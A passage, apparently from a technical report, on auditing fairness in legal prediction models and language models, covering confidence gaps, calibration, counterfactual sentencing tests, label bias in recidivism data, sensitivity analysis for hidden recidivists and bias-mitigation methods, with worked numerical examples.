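The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With two possible answers, a temperature of T turns a probability p into:

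p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

A model that gives "violation" a probability of 65% will choose it in about 65% of runs at a temperature of 1, 78% at 0.5, and almost all runs at 0. An auditor therefore has to use the same temperature for every group and report it, which may be impossible with a consumer chatbot that does not show the setting.

Repeating an identical prompt also does not show how much an answer depends on the wording. Liu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence by counting its answers over ten prompts. On the first dataset, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time when the prompts were identical and 73% of the time when they were rephrased.

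### Stated confidence

The easiest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask how confident it is. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 short cases on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot | Average stated confidence | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or more |
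|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI reported a confidence of at least 9 for every answer it got wrong, so a lawyer who checked only the answers below 9 would have caught none of its mistakes. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which John and colleagues acknowledge could have raised the confidence scores.

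Broader tests show that accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser.

Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern would make the gap in confidence between two groups smaller than the gap in accuracy. For example, if a model is correct in 90% of one group's cases and 60% of another's, but its average stated confidence is 88% and 80%, the accuracy gap is 30 points and the confidence gap is only 8.

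A model's stated confidence can be higher for the group it judges less accurately. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) tested how well a Llama model judged the reading difficulty of encyclopedia articles. The model judged 94.7% of the French articles and 88.7% of the English ones correctly, yet its stated confidence was higher for the English articles. In a court that works in several languages, an auditor who relied on stated confidence could misidentify which language group the model judges less accurately.

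Large language models can be well calibrated. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that strong models typically had calibration errors of 5 points or less when they forecast real events. Saka found much larger errors on human rights cases, which suggests that these results may not carry over to court cases.

### When high confidence is the warning sign

*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes UCerF, a fairness score that combines a model's confidence with its correctness. In the paper's main example, a doctor gives a nurse a present because it is "his" or "her" birthday. The pronoun refers to the nurse in both versions, because people usually give presents to the person whose birthday it is.

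Models A and B both choose the nurse when the pronoun is "her" and wrongly choose the doctor when it is "his". They are equally biased if measured by accuracy alone. But Wang and colleagues judge Model A to be more biased because it is highly confident in its stereotyped mistake and Model B is not.

UCerF first turns the entropy H of a prediction into a certainty score c. With k possible answers:

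c = (k − 2^H) / (k − 1)

The score is 0 when all answers are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. The next step gives each prediction a desirability D, which is +c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. The fairness score for a pair of sentences compares the two versions:

U = 1 − ½ |D₁ − D₂|

A score of 1 means equal treatment, and 0 means that the model was certain and right about one version and certain and wrong about the other. With invented confidence levels, the example works out as follows:

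| | Confidence for "her" (right) | Confidence for "his" (wrong) | D for "her" | D for "his" | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 95% | 0.78 | −0.78 | 0.22 |
| Model B | 95% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.59 |

This reverses the proposal in BayesJudge. An auditor looking for low confidence would investigate Model B, although Model A is more strongly biased toward the stereotype.

Low confidence can be a warning sign even when the answer is correct. In one test, Falcon-40B was given a sentence in which a physician complimented a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness, and it correctly matched both pronouns to the nurse. With "her", it gave the nurse a probability of 83.0% and the physician 1.7%, but with "his" it gave them 38.6% and 37.1%. The pair scored only 0.55 because the model was close to guessing when the nurse was a man. Whether high or low confidence is the warning sign therefore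 depends on whether the answer is correct, so an auditor without reliable outcomes cannot tell which to look for.

UCerF also has weaknesses. A model that gave every answer a probability of 50% would be useless but get a perfect score. Among ten open models tested on sentences with a clear answer, Pythia-1B had the lowest accuracy, at 65%, and the highest UCerF score, at 0.82. Mistral-7B was right 80% of the time but had the lowest UCerF score, 0.68, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its high confidence in wrong answers. They recommend considering accuracy alongside fairness.

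The published formula also handles ambiguous sentences poorly. When neither answer is right, it sets D to +c whichever answer the model prefers. A model that was 95% confident in "nurse" for "her" and 95% confident in "doctor" for "his" would score a perfect 1, despite following the stereotype both times. Many contested legal cases are ambiguous in this way. Using the court's ruling as the right answer would avoid the problem but would reward a model for confidently repeating a discriminatory decision.

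Demographic details can produce high confidence. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared decisions with and without information about race and gender. Adding that information moved GPT-4.1's score (z in the logistic formula) up or down by 3.85 on average, enough to change a probability of 50% to 98% or 2%.

### Sentencing tests in *LLMs on Trial*

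*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of bias in a legal setting, covering 16 language models and 65 attributes that should not affect sentencing. The researchers changed one attribute at a time in the facts of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions. The models then gave a prison sentence for each version.

Some attributes describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and sexual orientation. Others concern the court process, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. Hu and colleagues left out cases where an attribute could be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

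They used three measures:

- **Inconsistency** is the share of judgments for which the sentence changes when an attribute changes, averaged over all attributes.
- **Bias** is a systematic change in one direction, such as longer sentences for men. A regression compares versions of the same case and tests whether the average change is statistically significant.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some people than for others.

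A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be biased. If the real sentence is 150 months for both a man and a woman, and the model gives the man 100 months and the woman 200, both errors are 50 months but in opposite directions.

At a temperature of 0, average inconsistency was above 15%. Some of this may be random, since language models can give different answers to identical prompts even at that setting. Running each unchanged case twice would show how much of the inconsistency is random.

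Hu and colleagues tested for bias by comparing 96 attribute values with a reference value, such as female with male. At the 5% level, chance alone would make about five of these comparisons significant. In 14 of 15 models, the number of significant comparisons was too high to attribute to chance. Imbalanced inaccuracy was also significant in 14 of the 15. Demographic attributes produced more bias than other attributes, and newer or larger models did no better. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

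Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *JustEva*, turned the method into a free toolkit. A user connects a language model or uploads its answers, and the toolkit calculates the three measures and displays them in tables and charts. Users can add attributes of their own. The toolkit's first test, at a temperature of 0, gave these results:

| Model | Inconsistency | Attributes with significant bias | Attributes with significant imbalanced inaccuracy |
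|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | 14.2% | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% | 30 | 29 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13.4% | 30 | 35 |

None of the three measures uses the model's confidence, so an auditor would have to collect that separately.

### Why accurate and consistent models showed more bias

Hu and colleagues found that the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones tended to have more significant biases. They suggest that these models learned the patterns in real judgments, including unfair ones. The direction of the biases supports this. When a defendant's sex or household registration affected a model's sentences, women generally received shorter ones and people registered in rural areas longer ones, as earlier research had found in real courts. Overall, though, the models were inaccurate, missing the real sentence by an average of 65 months.

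Hu and colleagues also found that models with more inconsistent output had fewer significant biases, and that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the number further. They write in their results that randomness may obscure bias, but in their conclusion that it may reduce it.

The first explanation is safer, because random variation makes a real difference harder to detect. Suppose a model adds an average of two months to the sentences of rural defendants, measured on 1,000 pairs of cases. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 20 months, the standard error is 0.63 months and the bias is clearly significant. If the standard deviation is 40 months, the standard error is 1.26 months and the bias is not significant at the 5% level, even though the model still adds two months on average. If the more accurate models were also less random, this could partly explain why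 they seemed more biased.

A less random model gives the same answer more often, so it looks more confident when asked the same question repeatedly. Hu and colleagues did not measure confidence directly, but their results suggest that the models that look most confident may also have the most detectable bias. An auditor who investigated only the models with unstable answers could miss the biased ones.

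### Uniform answers about what is reasonable

Judges and juries often have to decide whether someone behaved reasonably, a question on which sensible people disagree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compares the answers of 26 language models with those of 500 people on 25 numerical questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Each model answered every question 20 times. About half of the people said what amount would be reasonable, and the rest said what would be ideal.

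The models' typical answers were often close to people's, but the models' answers usually varied much less than people's did. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. In the table below, the spread is the median distance from the median answer.

| Question | People: median | People: spread | Models: median | Models: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
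| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again (%) | 50 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 8 | 90 | 60 |

The question about immigration detention is an exception, because the models disagreed more than people did. Their median was also nine times as high.

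Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a bachelor's degree than to those of other respondents, but the differences were small. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. The largest gap was for education, at 0.706 with people who had a bachelor's degree and 0.687 with those who did not.

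Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the statistical tests make them look stronger than they are. The researchers simulated respondents by drawing answers at random from each group, and the published figures imply about 10,000 draws per group, enough to make even a tiny difference statistically significant. The real sample was far smaller, with only about 65 non-white people among those who gave a reasonable amount. Men and women differed significantly on only two of the 25 questions.

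The uniformity of the model's answers is a more serious problem for a check based on confidence. Suppose 55% of jurors would find the defendant's conduct reasonable in cases involving one group, and 90% would in cases involving another. The variances of the jurors' answers are 0.25 and 0.09, so a good model should be much less certain about the first group. If a language model answers "reasonable" in all 20 runs for both groups, its variance is zero for both, and the auditor finds no gap.

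Asking several companies' models may not help, because the answers were similar across models as well as within them. An ensemble of such models would show little epistemic uncertainty even on a question that divides the public. An auditor could check for this by giving a sample of each group's cases to a varied panel of people and comparing the panel's rate of disagreement with the rate at which the model changes its answer.

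## Testing for the suspected bias directly

A confidence gap can have many causes, so an auditor needs other tests to narrow them down. The auditor can compare error rates and calibration between groups, add cases from the group whose predictions are less certain, change the demographic attribute in a case, re-examine a sample of labels, or compare recorded decisions with those of a modelled fair judge. Label bias is the hardest fault to find because most of these tests treat the recorded outcomes as correct. Even without the true outcomes, an auditor can calculate how much label error it would take to change a conclusion.

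### Error rates and calibration within groups

For the first test, the auditor needs predictions, recorded outcomes and group membership for people not in the training data. The auditor calculates the false positive rate, false negative rate and calibration error for each group. If the model is well calibrated for both groups and makes more mistakes on the group it is less confident about, its lower confidence is justified, and the auditor can look for missing facts or a shortage of cases. If calibration differs between the groups, the model's confidence is not comparable across them until someone corrects the calibration.

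Different measures can disagree about which group a model is biased against. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on a US government dataset. All four wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. But their predictions that someone would not reoffend were correct more often for white people, by 1 to 5 points. Joshi counts the first result as bias against Black people and the second as bias against white people. An auditor should therefore choose the measure according to which mistake does more harm.

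A tool can also rank people well in every group and still be poorly calibrated for some groups. The National Institute of Justice (2024) reviewed PATTERN, the risk score of the US federal prison system, and found it accurate across five racial and ethnic groups. But the review also found that its general recidivism scores overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, these scores overstate Black people's reoffending by more than recorded outcomes suggest.

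### Why biased labels pass a calibration test

If the same error affects the training and test records, the model learns the error and a calibration test then confirms it.

In the earlier label bias calculation, group B's true reoffending rate was 40%, but the records wrongly listed a third of its non-reoffenders as reoffenders. The same error affects people at every level of risk:

| True risk | Recorded rate | Model's prediction | Calibration error against the records | Overstatement of the true risk |
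|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 30 points |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 10 points |

The model is perfectly calibrated against the records, yet it overstates the risk for everyone in the table, and most for the people least likely to reoffend.

Error rates have the same weakness, which *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* calls the "biased ruler effect". In one image dataset, raising the share of biased labels from 50% to 75% reduced the measured performance gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. Image labels differ from court records, but the arithmetic problem is the same. A developer who tried to close the measured gap could have widened the true one.

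### Adding cases from the less certain group

To test for a shortage of data, the auditor trains the model on increasing numbers of cases from the group with less certain predictions, such as 250, 500 and 1,000, and evaluates it on the same test cases each time. If the uncertainty comes from having too few cases, going from 250 to 1,000 should roughly halve the standard error of the group's estimates. If the gap in uncertainty between the groups barely changes, more cases of the same kind are unlikely to help.

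An auditor who cannot collect new cases can run the test in reverse by removing existing ones. Ceccon and colleagues did this with COMPAS data, measuring how often a logistic regression model correctly predicted that people would not reoffend. The gap between white and Black defendants was 17 points when the model was trained on all the data and 16 points when it was trained without any Black defendants. This suggests that adding more Black defendants would not have closed the gap, although the researchers did not measure the model's confidence.

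The test can give false reassurance when the labels are biased. Suppose the true rate is 40% in both groups, but group B's recorded rate is 60%. To stabilize its estimates for small groups, a model predicts group B's risk as a weighted average of group B's recorded rate and group A's rate of 40%. With n cases from group B, the weight on group B's recorded rate is n / (n + 100). The model's confidence for group A is 60%.

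| Cases from group B | Predicted risk | Distance from the recorded rate | Distance from the true rate | Confidence gap with group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 16 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 900 | 58% | 2 points | 18 points | 2 points |

With few cases, the model relies mostly on group A's accurate records. As cases accumulate, it learns from group B's biased records instead. Between 100 and 900 cases, the prediction moves further from the truth, even though calibration against the records improves and the confidence gap almost closes. An auditor looking at those two measures would wrongly conclude that the extra data had solved the problem.

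Li and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with census income data, in which far fewer women than men had high incomes. They simulated a fairer "true" label under which equal shares of women and men did. They started with ten people and added up to 200 more, using labels from the original data. Under a method designed to improve fairness, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against the original labels but grew when measured against the simulated ones.

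The researchers also compared five ways of choosing which cases to add. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases the model is least sure about, looked the fairest of the five when judged by the biased labels but was the least fair by the better ones. The results were similar for offensive language in Twitter posts, where the researchers deliberately used labels from the most biased annotators. The conditions were artificial or worst-case, but the results are relevant to an auditor who responds to low confidence by collecting more uncertain cases.

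### Changing only the demographic attribute

An auditor can apply the method used in the sentencing tests of large language models to any model they can run. They change only the defendant's sex or race in each case and compare the two predictions, which requires no recorded outcomes.

The auditor should compare probabilities as well as confidence, because confidence would stay the same if changing Daniel's race moved his risk from 65% to 35%.

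A consistent change in one direction shows that the model uses the attribute. The test will find nothing if the model never receives the attribute, as is common with risk scores, but such a model can still infer group membership from other inputs. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the other inputs predict the group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data and 0.93 for gender in census data.

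The facts that stay the same may also reflect past discrimination. If heavier policing led to one of Daniel's two convictions, changing his race in the file leaves that conviction in place. The prediction may not change, even though a man of another race who had behaved the same way would have a shorter record.

A change in the prediction does not always mean the model is less accurate. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a model that uses sex will give women lower probabilities and may be better calibrated as a result. The test cannot show whether a court may legally use sex in this way.

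### Re-examining a sample of labels

Checking the labels is the most direct test for label bias. The auditor draws a random sample of files from each group and has reviewers compare the recorded outcome with the original documents, preferably without knowing the person's group. Reviewers should count errors in each direction separately, because wrongly recorded rearrests raise predicted risk and missed ones lower it.

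Suppose the reviewers check 200 files from each group and find errors in 5% of one group's files and 15% of the other's. The difference is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. That is good evidence of unequal recording, but detecting a difference of only a few points would require a larger sample.

If errors are rare, most of the reviewers' time goes on correct files. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, propose a way to find suspect labels:

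1. Train a separate model for each group, and get each person's probability from a version that was not trained on that person.
2. For each group, calculate the average probability among people with a recorded rearrest and among people without one. Suppose these are 55% and 35%.
3. Flag people who have a recorded rearrest but a probability below 35%, and people who have none but a probability above 55%.

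Using a separate model for each group is important. In an artificial dataset where one group made up 70% of the cases, a single model learned mainly from that group and flagged many correct favourable labels in the smaller group. Deleting the flagged labels would have added to the bias.

The method was designed to delete suspect labels, but for recidivism data it is safer to use it to choose which records to review. Among 100 people with a 20% risk, about 20 will reoffend, and the method would flag all 20 even if every record were correct. It also assumes that within a group, the chance of a label error depends only on the true outcome. If errors are concentrated in one neighbourhood and the model's inputs include where people live, the model may learn to reproduce the errors, and the method would then miss them.

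An auditor can confirm from the file that an arrest took place, but not that the person committed an offence, or that people who were not arrested committed none. To investigate that gap, the auditor needs a different outcome. Ceccon and colleagues recommend evaluating several, though each has faults. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes arrests for violent crime as more meaningful than arrests for any offence, but less common. Singh and Castillo note that a return to prison does not always indicate a new offence. If one group's predicted risk is much higher than another's for any arrest but not for violent arrests, unequal enforcement of minor offences is a plausible explanation.

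### How much label error would overturn the result

Often no better outcome measure exists, but the auditor can assume a range of label error rates, recalculate the fairness measures for each, and find the rate at which the conclusion changes. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell developed this sensitivity analysis for risk scores in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*.

They call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists". To keep the explanation simple, they assume there are no false arrests and all hidden recidivists are white. The assumed number of hidden recidivists therefore represents how many more white reoffenders than Black reoffenders avoid arrest. The method also works when both groups include hidden recidivists.

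Let h be the number of hidden recidivists in a group. The model labels h₁ of them high risk and h₀ low risk. TP, FP, TN and FN are the recorded numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The corrected measures are:

False positive rate = (FP − h₁) / (FP + TN − h)

False negative rate = (FN + h₀) / (FN + TP + h)

Predictive value = (TP + h₁) / (TP + FP)

Predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. Counting hidden recidivists correctly moves them from the non-reoffenders to the reoffenders without changing the model's labels.

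In a hypothetical group A of 100 people, the police rearrest 40. The model labels 24 of those 40 high risk and misses 16. It also labels 15 of the other 60 high risk. In group B, whose records are accurate, 50 of 100 people reoffend. If ten more people in group A reoffended without being rearrested, the two groups' reoffending rates would be equal.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive value |
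|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 40% | 30% | 64% |
| Group A, as recorded | 25% | 40% | 62% |
| Group A, all ten labelled low risk | 30% | 52% | 62% |
| Group A, six labelled high risk and four low | 18% | 40% | 77% |
| Group A, all ten labelled high risk | 10% | 32% | 87% |

According to the records, a high-risk label has almost the same predictive value in both groups. But if the auditor accepts a difference of up to 5 points, three hidden recidivists whom the model labelled high risk are enough to exceed it. The finding that group B has the higher false positive rate is much less sensitive to hidden recidivists. Reversing it would take at least 23 in group A, all labelled low risk.

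Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS scores. If hidden recidivists made up 12% of white defendants, white and Black defendants would have the same reoffending rate. Even then, the racial gaps in error rates would be larger than in the records for most ways of dividing the hidden recidivists between high and low risk.

This kind of error cannot exaggerate both recorded gaps. The true gap in false positive rates is smaller than the recorded one only if the model labelled at most 23% of the hidden recidivists high risk, and the true gap in false negative rates is smaller only if it labelled at least 52% of them high risk.

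The finding that COMPAS was calibrated across races depends on there being few hidden recidivists among white defendants. COMPAS passed one standard test of calibration, with a p-value of 0.49, but it would fail with 20 hidden recidivists, under 1% of white defendants, if they all had a score of 8. With a limit on how many could share a score, 30 would be enough. COMPAS could fail a second test, based on logistic regression, if hidden recidivists made up 4% of white defendants. At about 7%, it would fail however they were distributed across scores.

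The second dataset covered people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. The researchers built their own risk score, which overestimated the rearrest risk of white people relative to Black people. That apparent bias would disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders (1,001 people) had avoided arrest. If many more had done so, the score could instead be underestimating white people's risk of reoffending.

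These thresholds show that a small amount of error could change a conclusion, but they don't show that the error exists. They also depend on which scores the hidden recidivists have. Simulations by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that hidden recidivists would usually be spread across the range of scores, so the worst cases are probably too pessimistic.

The data cannot show how many reoffenders avoided arrest. Two published methods for estimating the share of white reoffenders who did so gave 13% and 55% with the same type of model. An auditor has to take a plausible range from outside evidence, such as surveys of victims or offenders.

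Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extended the analysis to false convictions and to people whose outcomes are missing. They found at least one serious measurement problem in each of 14 common fairness datasets. On census income data, they found that if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing from the data, a model trained to have equal error rates could be as unfair as the measure allows.

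Measures that rely heavily on outcomes, especially predictive value, were the most fragile. Demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction and uses no outcomes, was the most robust. Errors in the test labels cannot affect a comparison of average confidence either, but errors in the training labels can, because they change the predictions.

Fawkes and colleagues also warn that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. For example, the false negative rate stays the same if every reoffender in a group is equally likely to avoid arrest, as in the row above where six hidden recidivists are labelled high risk and four are labelled low risk. The auditor should first run the analysis with as few assumptions as possible, then add others one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

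### Data bias profiles

It would be more convenient to detect label bias from the dataset alone. Ceccon and colleagues attempt this with a "data bias profile", which measures three faults separately:

- **Underrepresentation** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- **Proxies** are facts that reveal group membership. The measure is the score from 0.5 to 1 described above.
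- **Label bias** is measured by the "separation difference", which compares how well a model ranks people with favourable outcomes above people with unfavourable ones.

The formula for the last measure is:

Separation difference = ½ [(W_A − W_D) + (X_AD − X_DA)]

W_A and W_D are the shares of pairs that the model ranks correctly within the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. X_AD is the share ranked correctly when the person with the favourable outcome is from the advantaged group and the other is from the disadvantaged group. X_DA is the share with the groups reversed. If the four values are 0.75, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.60, the separation difference is (0.08 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.14. A high value is meant to suggest that the disadvantaged group's labels are less reliable.

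The researchers tested the profile by adding each fault to seven datasets. In nearly all of them, each measure rose with the fault it was meant to detect and stayed fairly stable when they added the others. The exception was COMPAS, the only criminal justice dataset used to predict outcomes for individuals, where the separation difference barely rose as label bias increased.

The gap between groups in the model's results did not reveal the label bias in COMPAS either. When the researchers changed every favourable label for Black defendants in the training data to an unfavourable one, the gap in correct "no reoffence" predictions fell from 17 points to 15. The other inputs are only weakly related to race, so the changed labels made the model's results worse for white defendants as well as Black defendants.

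The separation difference can also be high when every label is correct. Suppose everyone in the advantaged group has a 70% chance of a favourable outcome and everyone in the disadvantaged group has a 40% chance. The model cannot rank people within either group, so W_A and W_D are equal. It always ranks advantaged people above disadvantaged people, so X_AD is 1, X_DA is 0 and the separation difference is 0.5.

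Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ. They set no threshold for a worrying value and present the profile as a prototype for comparing datasets. The measures of representation and proxies are already useful for a legal audit, but a low separation difference does not justify skipping a review of the labels.

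### Comparing decisions with a modelled fair judge

An auditor of a judgment model also has to ask whether the court's decisions were fair. Sargent and Weber addressed this by training two models on the Cook County data. The first predicts what a "typical" judge would do. The second, the "fair" judge, learns from the same decisions but must also satisfy a fairness rule.

The researchers studied whether defendants got a "free bond" (release without payment) and whether a plea bargain reduced the charge. The data covered about 35,000 narcotics cases and 12,000 theft cases for each type of decision. The models used seven facts, including the offence, the class of charge, the defendant's age and the judge, but not race or gender.

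The researchers tried three fairness rules, one of which was demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires the model to be right equally often about people who actually received the favourable decision. Equalised odds adds equal false positive rates. With logistic regression and demographic parity, the gaps between groups in favourable predictions were:

| Decision | Typical judge | Fair judge |
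|---|---|---|
| Free bond, narcotics | 6.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Free bond, theft | 10.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Reduced charge, narcotics | 6.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Reduced charge, theft | 12.1 points | 3.1 points |

The smaller gaps in the last column show that the fairness rule worked as intended, but they are not evidence that the judges' decisions were unfair, because the rule would also remove a gap with a legitimate cause. The seven facts do not include earlier convictions, which can affect both bail and plea bargains. An auditor would need to add earlier convictions before attributing the typical judge's gaps to discrimination.

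The gaps also depend on the model. For free bonds in theft cases, the typical judge's gap was 10.3 points with logistic regression but 2.6 points with a more flexible method based on decision trees. Satisfying one rule could also break another. For reduced charges in narcotics cases, satisfying demographic parity increased the gap in true positive rates from 1.4 to 9.1 points.

Sargent and Weber conclude that the large number of Black men in the data contributes significantly to the bias, because the gaps usually shrank when they balanced the data. However, they balanced the two outcomes, not the demographic groups. In the theft data on reduced charges, the outcomes were already split 51% to 49%, so balancing removed under 2% of the cases, yet the gap fell from 12.1 to 4.1 points. This suggests that the estimates are unstable, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

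Two of the fairness rules also treat the recorded decisions as correct. If judges wrongly refused release to many members of one group, equal opportunity would protect only the members they released. Demographic parity avoids this problem but ignores real differences between cases. The method also models average behaviour, so a few unfair judges could go unnoticed among many fair ones, as the researchers point out.

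An auditor can still use the two models to choose cases for review. If the model of the typical judge predicts detention and the model of the fair judge predicts release, a lawyer can read the file and check whether the reasons for detention are sound.

### Matching the evidence to an explanation

The table combines the confidence gap with the results of adding cases and checking calibration. It assumes each group has enough test cases for a reliable calibration estimate. Some patterns fit several explanations, so each row includes a further test.

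| Confidence gap | Effect of adding cases | Calibration against the records | Explanations the pattern supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Gap shrinks | Equal | Too few cases, or a model that is learning biased labels | Re-examine a sample of labels, including those of the new cases |
| Yes | Gap stays the same | Equal | Missing facts, different base rates, disagreement among judges or moderate label bias | Adjust for base rates, add facts about each case, then re-examine labels |
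| Yes | Gap stays the same | Unequal | A type of model that does not suit one group, or facts that predict differently in each group | Try a more flexible model, correct calibration for each group and compare again |
| Yes, with more certainty about the disadvantaged group | Gap stays the same | Equal | A base rate further from 50%, severe label bias, selective labels or consistent discrimination | Check whose outcomes are missing, change the demographic attribute and read a sample of decisions |
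| No | Still no gap | Unequal | Overconfidence about one group that hides a real gap | Correct calibration for each group and compare confidence again |
| No | Still no gap | Equal | Sound data, strong label bias that leaves confidence unchanged, or discrimination that is as predictable as fair treatment | Run a sensitivity analysis and compare with a second outcome; for judgments, have lawyers review a sample of decisions |

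## Acting on a confidence gap

Once an auditor has found a confidence gap and tested its likely causes, the organisation that uses the model can retrain it, withhold its least certain predictions or show those predictions with a warning. Each response can leave some people worse off. Retraining can make accuracy more equal but confidence less reliable, and withholding uncertain predictions can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The law also limits what courts and other public bodies may do.

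### Retraining the model

The right repair depends on the cause. If reviewers find wrong outcomes in the files, the developer has to correct them, and if one group's files lack useful facts, someone has to record those facts. Researchers have also developed general training methods meant to make a model work equally well for every group. Santosh and Chowdhury tested six of them on the FairLex cases, grouping the cases in ten ways, such as by gender, language or region.

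The simplest method, balanced sampling, puts equal numbers of cases from each group into every batch of training data. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently does worst. Adversarial removal trains a second model to predict a person's group from the first model's internal representation of the case, and changes the first model to make that prediction harder. The other three methods penalise differences between groups in the model's errors, in its internal representations or in the decision rule that would work best.

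Santosh and Chowdhury measured each gap as the standard deviation of the groups' scores. With two groups, this is half the difference between them, so F1 scores of 48.2 for men and 45.1 for women give a gap of 1.55. Balanced sampling had these effects:

| Cases and groups | F1 gap | Refinement gap | Change in average area | Change in area gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights court, age | 3.45 → 3.34 | 7.06 → 7.03 | −6% | −7% |
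| Human rights court, gender | 1.55 → 0.26 | 1.06 → 1.50 | −6% | −7% |
| Human rights court, state | 3.25 → 3.14 | 8.62 → 8.38 | −6% | −5% |
| Switzerland, region | 3.59 → 2.94 | 4.82 → 4.47 | +16% | +17% |
| Switzerland, language | 3.02 → 3.93 | 1.66 → 1.95 | +33% | +20% |
| Switzerland, area of law | 9.28 → 9.09 | 5.81 → 6.28 | +26% | +22% |
| US Supreme Court, direction of decision | 1.25 → 1.50 | 1.27 → 0.83 | +3% | +22% |
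| US Supreme Court, respondent | 4.03 → 3.13 | 2.48 → 3.72 | +17% | +11% |
| China, region | 3.15 → 2.90 | 3.80 → 4.20 | +7% | +5% |
| China, gender | 0.23 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.29 | +24% | +23% |

The F1 gap narrowed in seven of the ten rows, but the gap in the area under the risk-coverage curve widened in seven. Across all six methods, the F1 gap narrowed in 29 of 60 tests, and the area gap widened in 24 of those 29. Santosh and Chowdhury conclude that mitigation methods often make differences in reliability worse.

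The measure exaggerates this effect, because the reported areas grow with the size of the group. A method that makes predictions less reliable for everyone therefore widens the gap too. With Chinese men and women, for example, balanced sampling raised the average area by 24% and the gap by 23%. The average area rose in 55 of the 60 tests.

Refinement does not grow with group size. Measured this way, the reliability gap widened in 32 of the 60 tests, including 17 of the 29 in which the F1 gap narrowed. The methods were therefore about as likely to widen the reliability gap as to narrow it. This finding is weaker, but it still means that a developer who equalises F1 scores cannot assume the model's confidence has become equally reliable across groups.

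Many of the changes are small. Santosh and Chowdhury averaged five training runs but do not report how much the runs differed, so a fall from 3.45 to 3.34 may be due to chance. Balanced sampling worked best at the human rights court, where the average F1 score and area both improved and the gaps in both narrowed for all three groupings.

A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for everyone. Between Chinese men and women, adversarial removal cut the F1 gap from 0.23 to 0.14 and the refinement gap from 0.67 to 0.19. But F1 fell from 59.2 to 54.0, and average refinement worsened from 30.7 to 34.9. An auditor should compare each group's scores before and after the repair.

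None of the six methods changes the recorded outcomes, so none corrects label bias. Giving more weight to a group with biased labels can make the problem worse.

### Closing the gap without changing a decision

A developer can also remove a confidence gap by rescaling the model's scores. In the logistic formula, a score of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Halving the score to 1 lowers the probability to 73%, which is still above 50%, so the decision stays the same.

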